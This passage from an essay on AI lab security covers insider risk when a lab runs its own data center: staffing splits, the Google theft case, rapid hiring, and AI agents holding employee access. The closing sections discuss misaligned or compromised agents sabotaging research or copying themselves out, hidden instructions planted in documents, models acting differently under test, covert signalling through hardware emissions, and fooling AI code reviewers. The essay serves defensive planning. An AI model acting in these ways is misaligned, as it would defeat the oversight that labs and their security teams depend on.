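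Dividing jobs takes more people. If one employee on each shift both repairs and administers servers, the lab needs five people to cover the week, but if it splits the job, it needs ten. The split lowers the lab's risk but raises its headcount, so a lab that had promised its board fewer trusted people might be tempted to merge the jobs again.

A lab that employs everyone can also let one monitoring team see all the records. Thiergart and colleagues want information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security to coordinate on insider threats, and to suspend a person's access when warning signs appear.

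Google's experience suggests that the benefit is real but limited. Google kept badge and login records in one database, which automated tools and analysts checked regularly, but it still overlooked Ding's uploads for 19 months. Some of the badge records were also false, because a colleague had made them for him.

Direct authority to investigate seems more valuable. Once Google took the matter seriously, it could lock Ding's laptop, search his network history and watch recordings from the building's entrance without asking anyone's permission. If Ding had worked for a provider, a customer would have had to persuade the provider to do all this, and the provider's lawyers might have been considering its own liability at the same time.

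But Google already had this authority on December 8, when it accepted Ding's signed statement. It apparently didn't search his older records until three weeks later. During that time he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer and booked his flight. To benefit from its authority, a lab should have a rule for when to use it, such as searching a year or two of an employee's transfers whenever it finds one that the employee shouldn't have made.

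A lab could also give one of the jobs back to an outsider. It might hire a security firm whose guards don't answer to the site manager, or send a copy of every log to an auditor who can't log in to the machines. That would restore some of the separation between companies. It would also add people to the trusted group that the lab had moved to its own data center to reduce, but outsiders who can only read logs add very little risk.

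### Hiring quickly and learning the job

A lab opening its first site needs all these people at about the same time. Anthropic announced its program in November 2025 and expected sites to open throughout 2026. If it and its partners meant to fill all 800 permanent jobs by the end of that year, they had to hire about 60 people a month, a pace that makes thorough vetting hard.

Many of the applicants will probably come from the cloud companies, which employ a large share of the people who know how to run a data center. A lab might therefore move to its own site to avoid trusting a provider's technicians, then hire some of the same technicians. The move might still reduce the risk, because they would work under the lab's rules and the lab could see their personnel files. But the improvement would have to come from those rules rather than from hiring more trustworthy people.

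New staff are also harder to monitor. Software that looks for suspicious behavior often compares people's actions with their usual behavior, and at a new site nobody has an established pattern yet. An alarm about a technician entering an unfamiliar hall at three in the morning could mean theft, or the technician could be lost. The monitoring team will see many such alarms in the first months, when the team itself is still learning, and may start to dismiss them.

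At sites that open in phases, construction crews may still be building the later halls when the first weights arrive. Anthropic's program involved three construction jobs for every permanent one. The lab has to keep those crews away from the finished halls while its guards are still learning the building.

Large cloud providers dealt with problems like these years ago. RAND's remark that organizations at SL1 gain protections from the cloud can therefore apply even to a rich lab that is well above SL1 overall, because the team running its first data center may still be near SL1. Experience in protecting software doesn't teach a lab how to run a guard force or keep track of thousands of discarded drives.

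Experience does not guarantee good security either. Microsoft, for example, stopped replacing old signing keys. A lab can also gain experience before it takes much risk. It could use a new site for released models or for experiments with smaller ones, and bring in its most valuable weights only after the staff have worked together for several months and an outside team has tried to break in. The delay would be expensive because the lab could not yet use the chips for the work it most wanted them to do.

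### AI agents with an employee's access

A lab's insiders include AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own by writing code and using other software. Labs now run large numbers of these agents internally. An agent with an engineer's permissions can reach whatever that engineer can. The SL5 draft lists insider threats that include misaligned or compromised models, which might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of the lab.

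A misaligned agent came out of training with goals its developers didn't intend. A compromised agent may have been harmless until an outsider influenced it, perhaps by hiding instructions in a document it would read. The outsider doesn't have to bribe anyone or get a candidate through vetting. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a separate area until software has screened it, with people reviewing whatever the software flags. They concede that no known method reliably detects manipulative content written by a skilled attacker.

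Changing who runs the data center doesn't remove these agents, because they belong to the lab and move with its software. The change may even give them more access, since a lab that takes over the layers beneath its own programs and is short of administrators will want agents to do some of the work. If the lab replaced ten night-shift administrators with agents, it could report that fewer people had access to the weights, even though the agents could reach the weights by every path the administrators had.

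A lab also can't count each agent as another employee. Employees decide separately whether to steal, but copies of one model share the same weights, so a hidden instruction that works on one copy will probably work on most of the others. Having one copy approve another's request therefore provides much less protection than a two-person rule. The lab would do better to require approval from a person, or at least from a different model.

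AI agents have some advantages over people as insiders. A lab can test a model in thousands of staged situations before giving it any access, and it can record everything the model does, which few employees would accept. It can also revoke every copy's access at once. The tests are only useful if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and researchers can't yet be sure of that.

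The SL5 draft has no measures specific to misaligned models. Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against foreign intelligence agencies to protect against many of the same threats, and they plan to address misaligned models more directly in later versions. Under their design, agents could write and run research experiments on the isolated network, but only in confined environments with few permissions and outside the weight enclaves. The draft also requires shielded racks inside the enclaves, partly because an advanced model might be able to send signals through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

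Code that an agent writes could still enter an enclave after the lab had tested and signed it. If the lab also uses AI to review that code, an attacker might be able to deceive both the AI that writes it and the AI that reviews it. Thiergart and colleagues mention malicious inputs designed to do this. A lab that wants people to check everything that runs next to its weights will need enough engineers to keep up with agents, which can write code much faster than engineers can read it.
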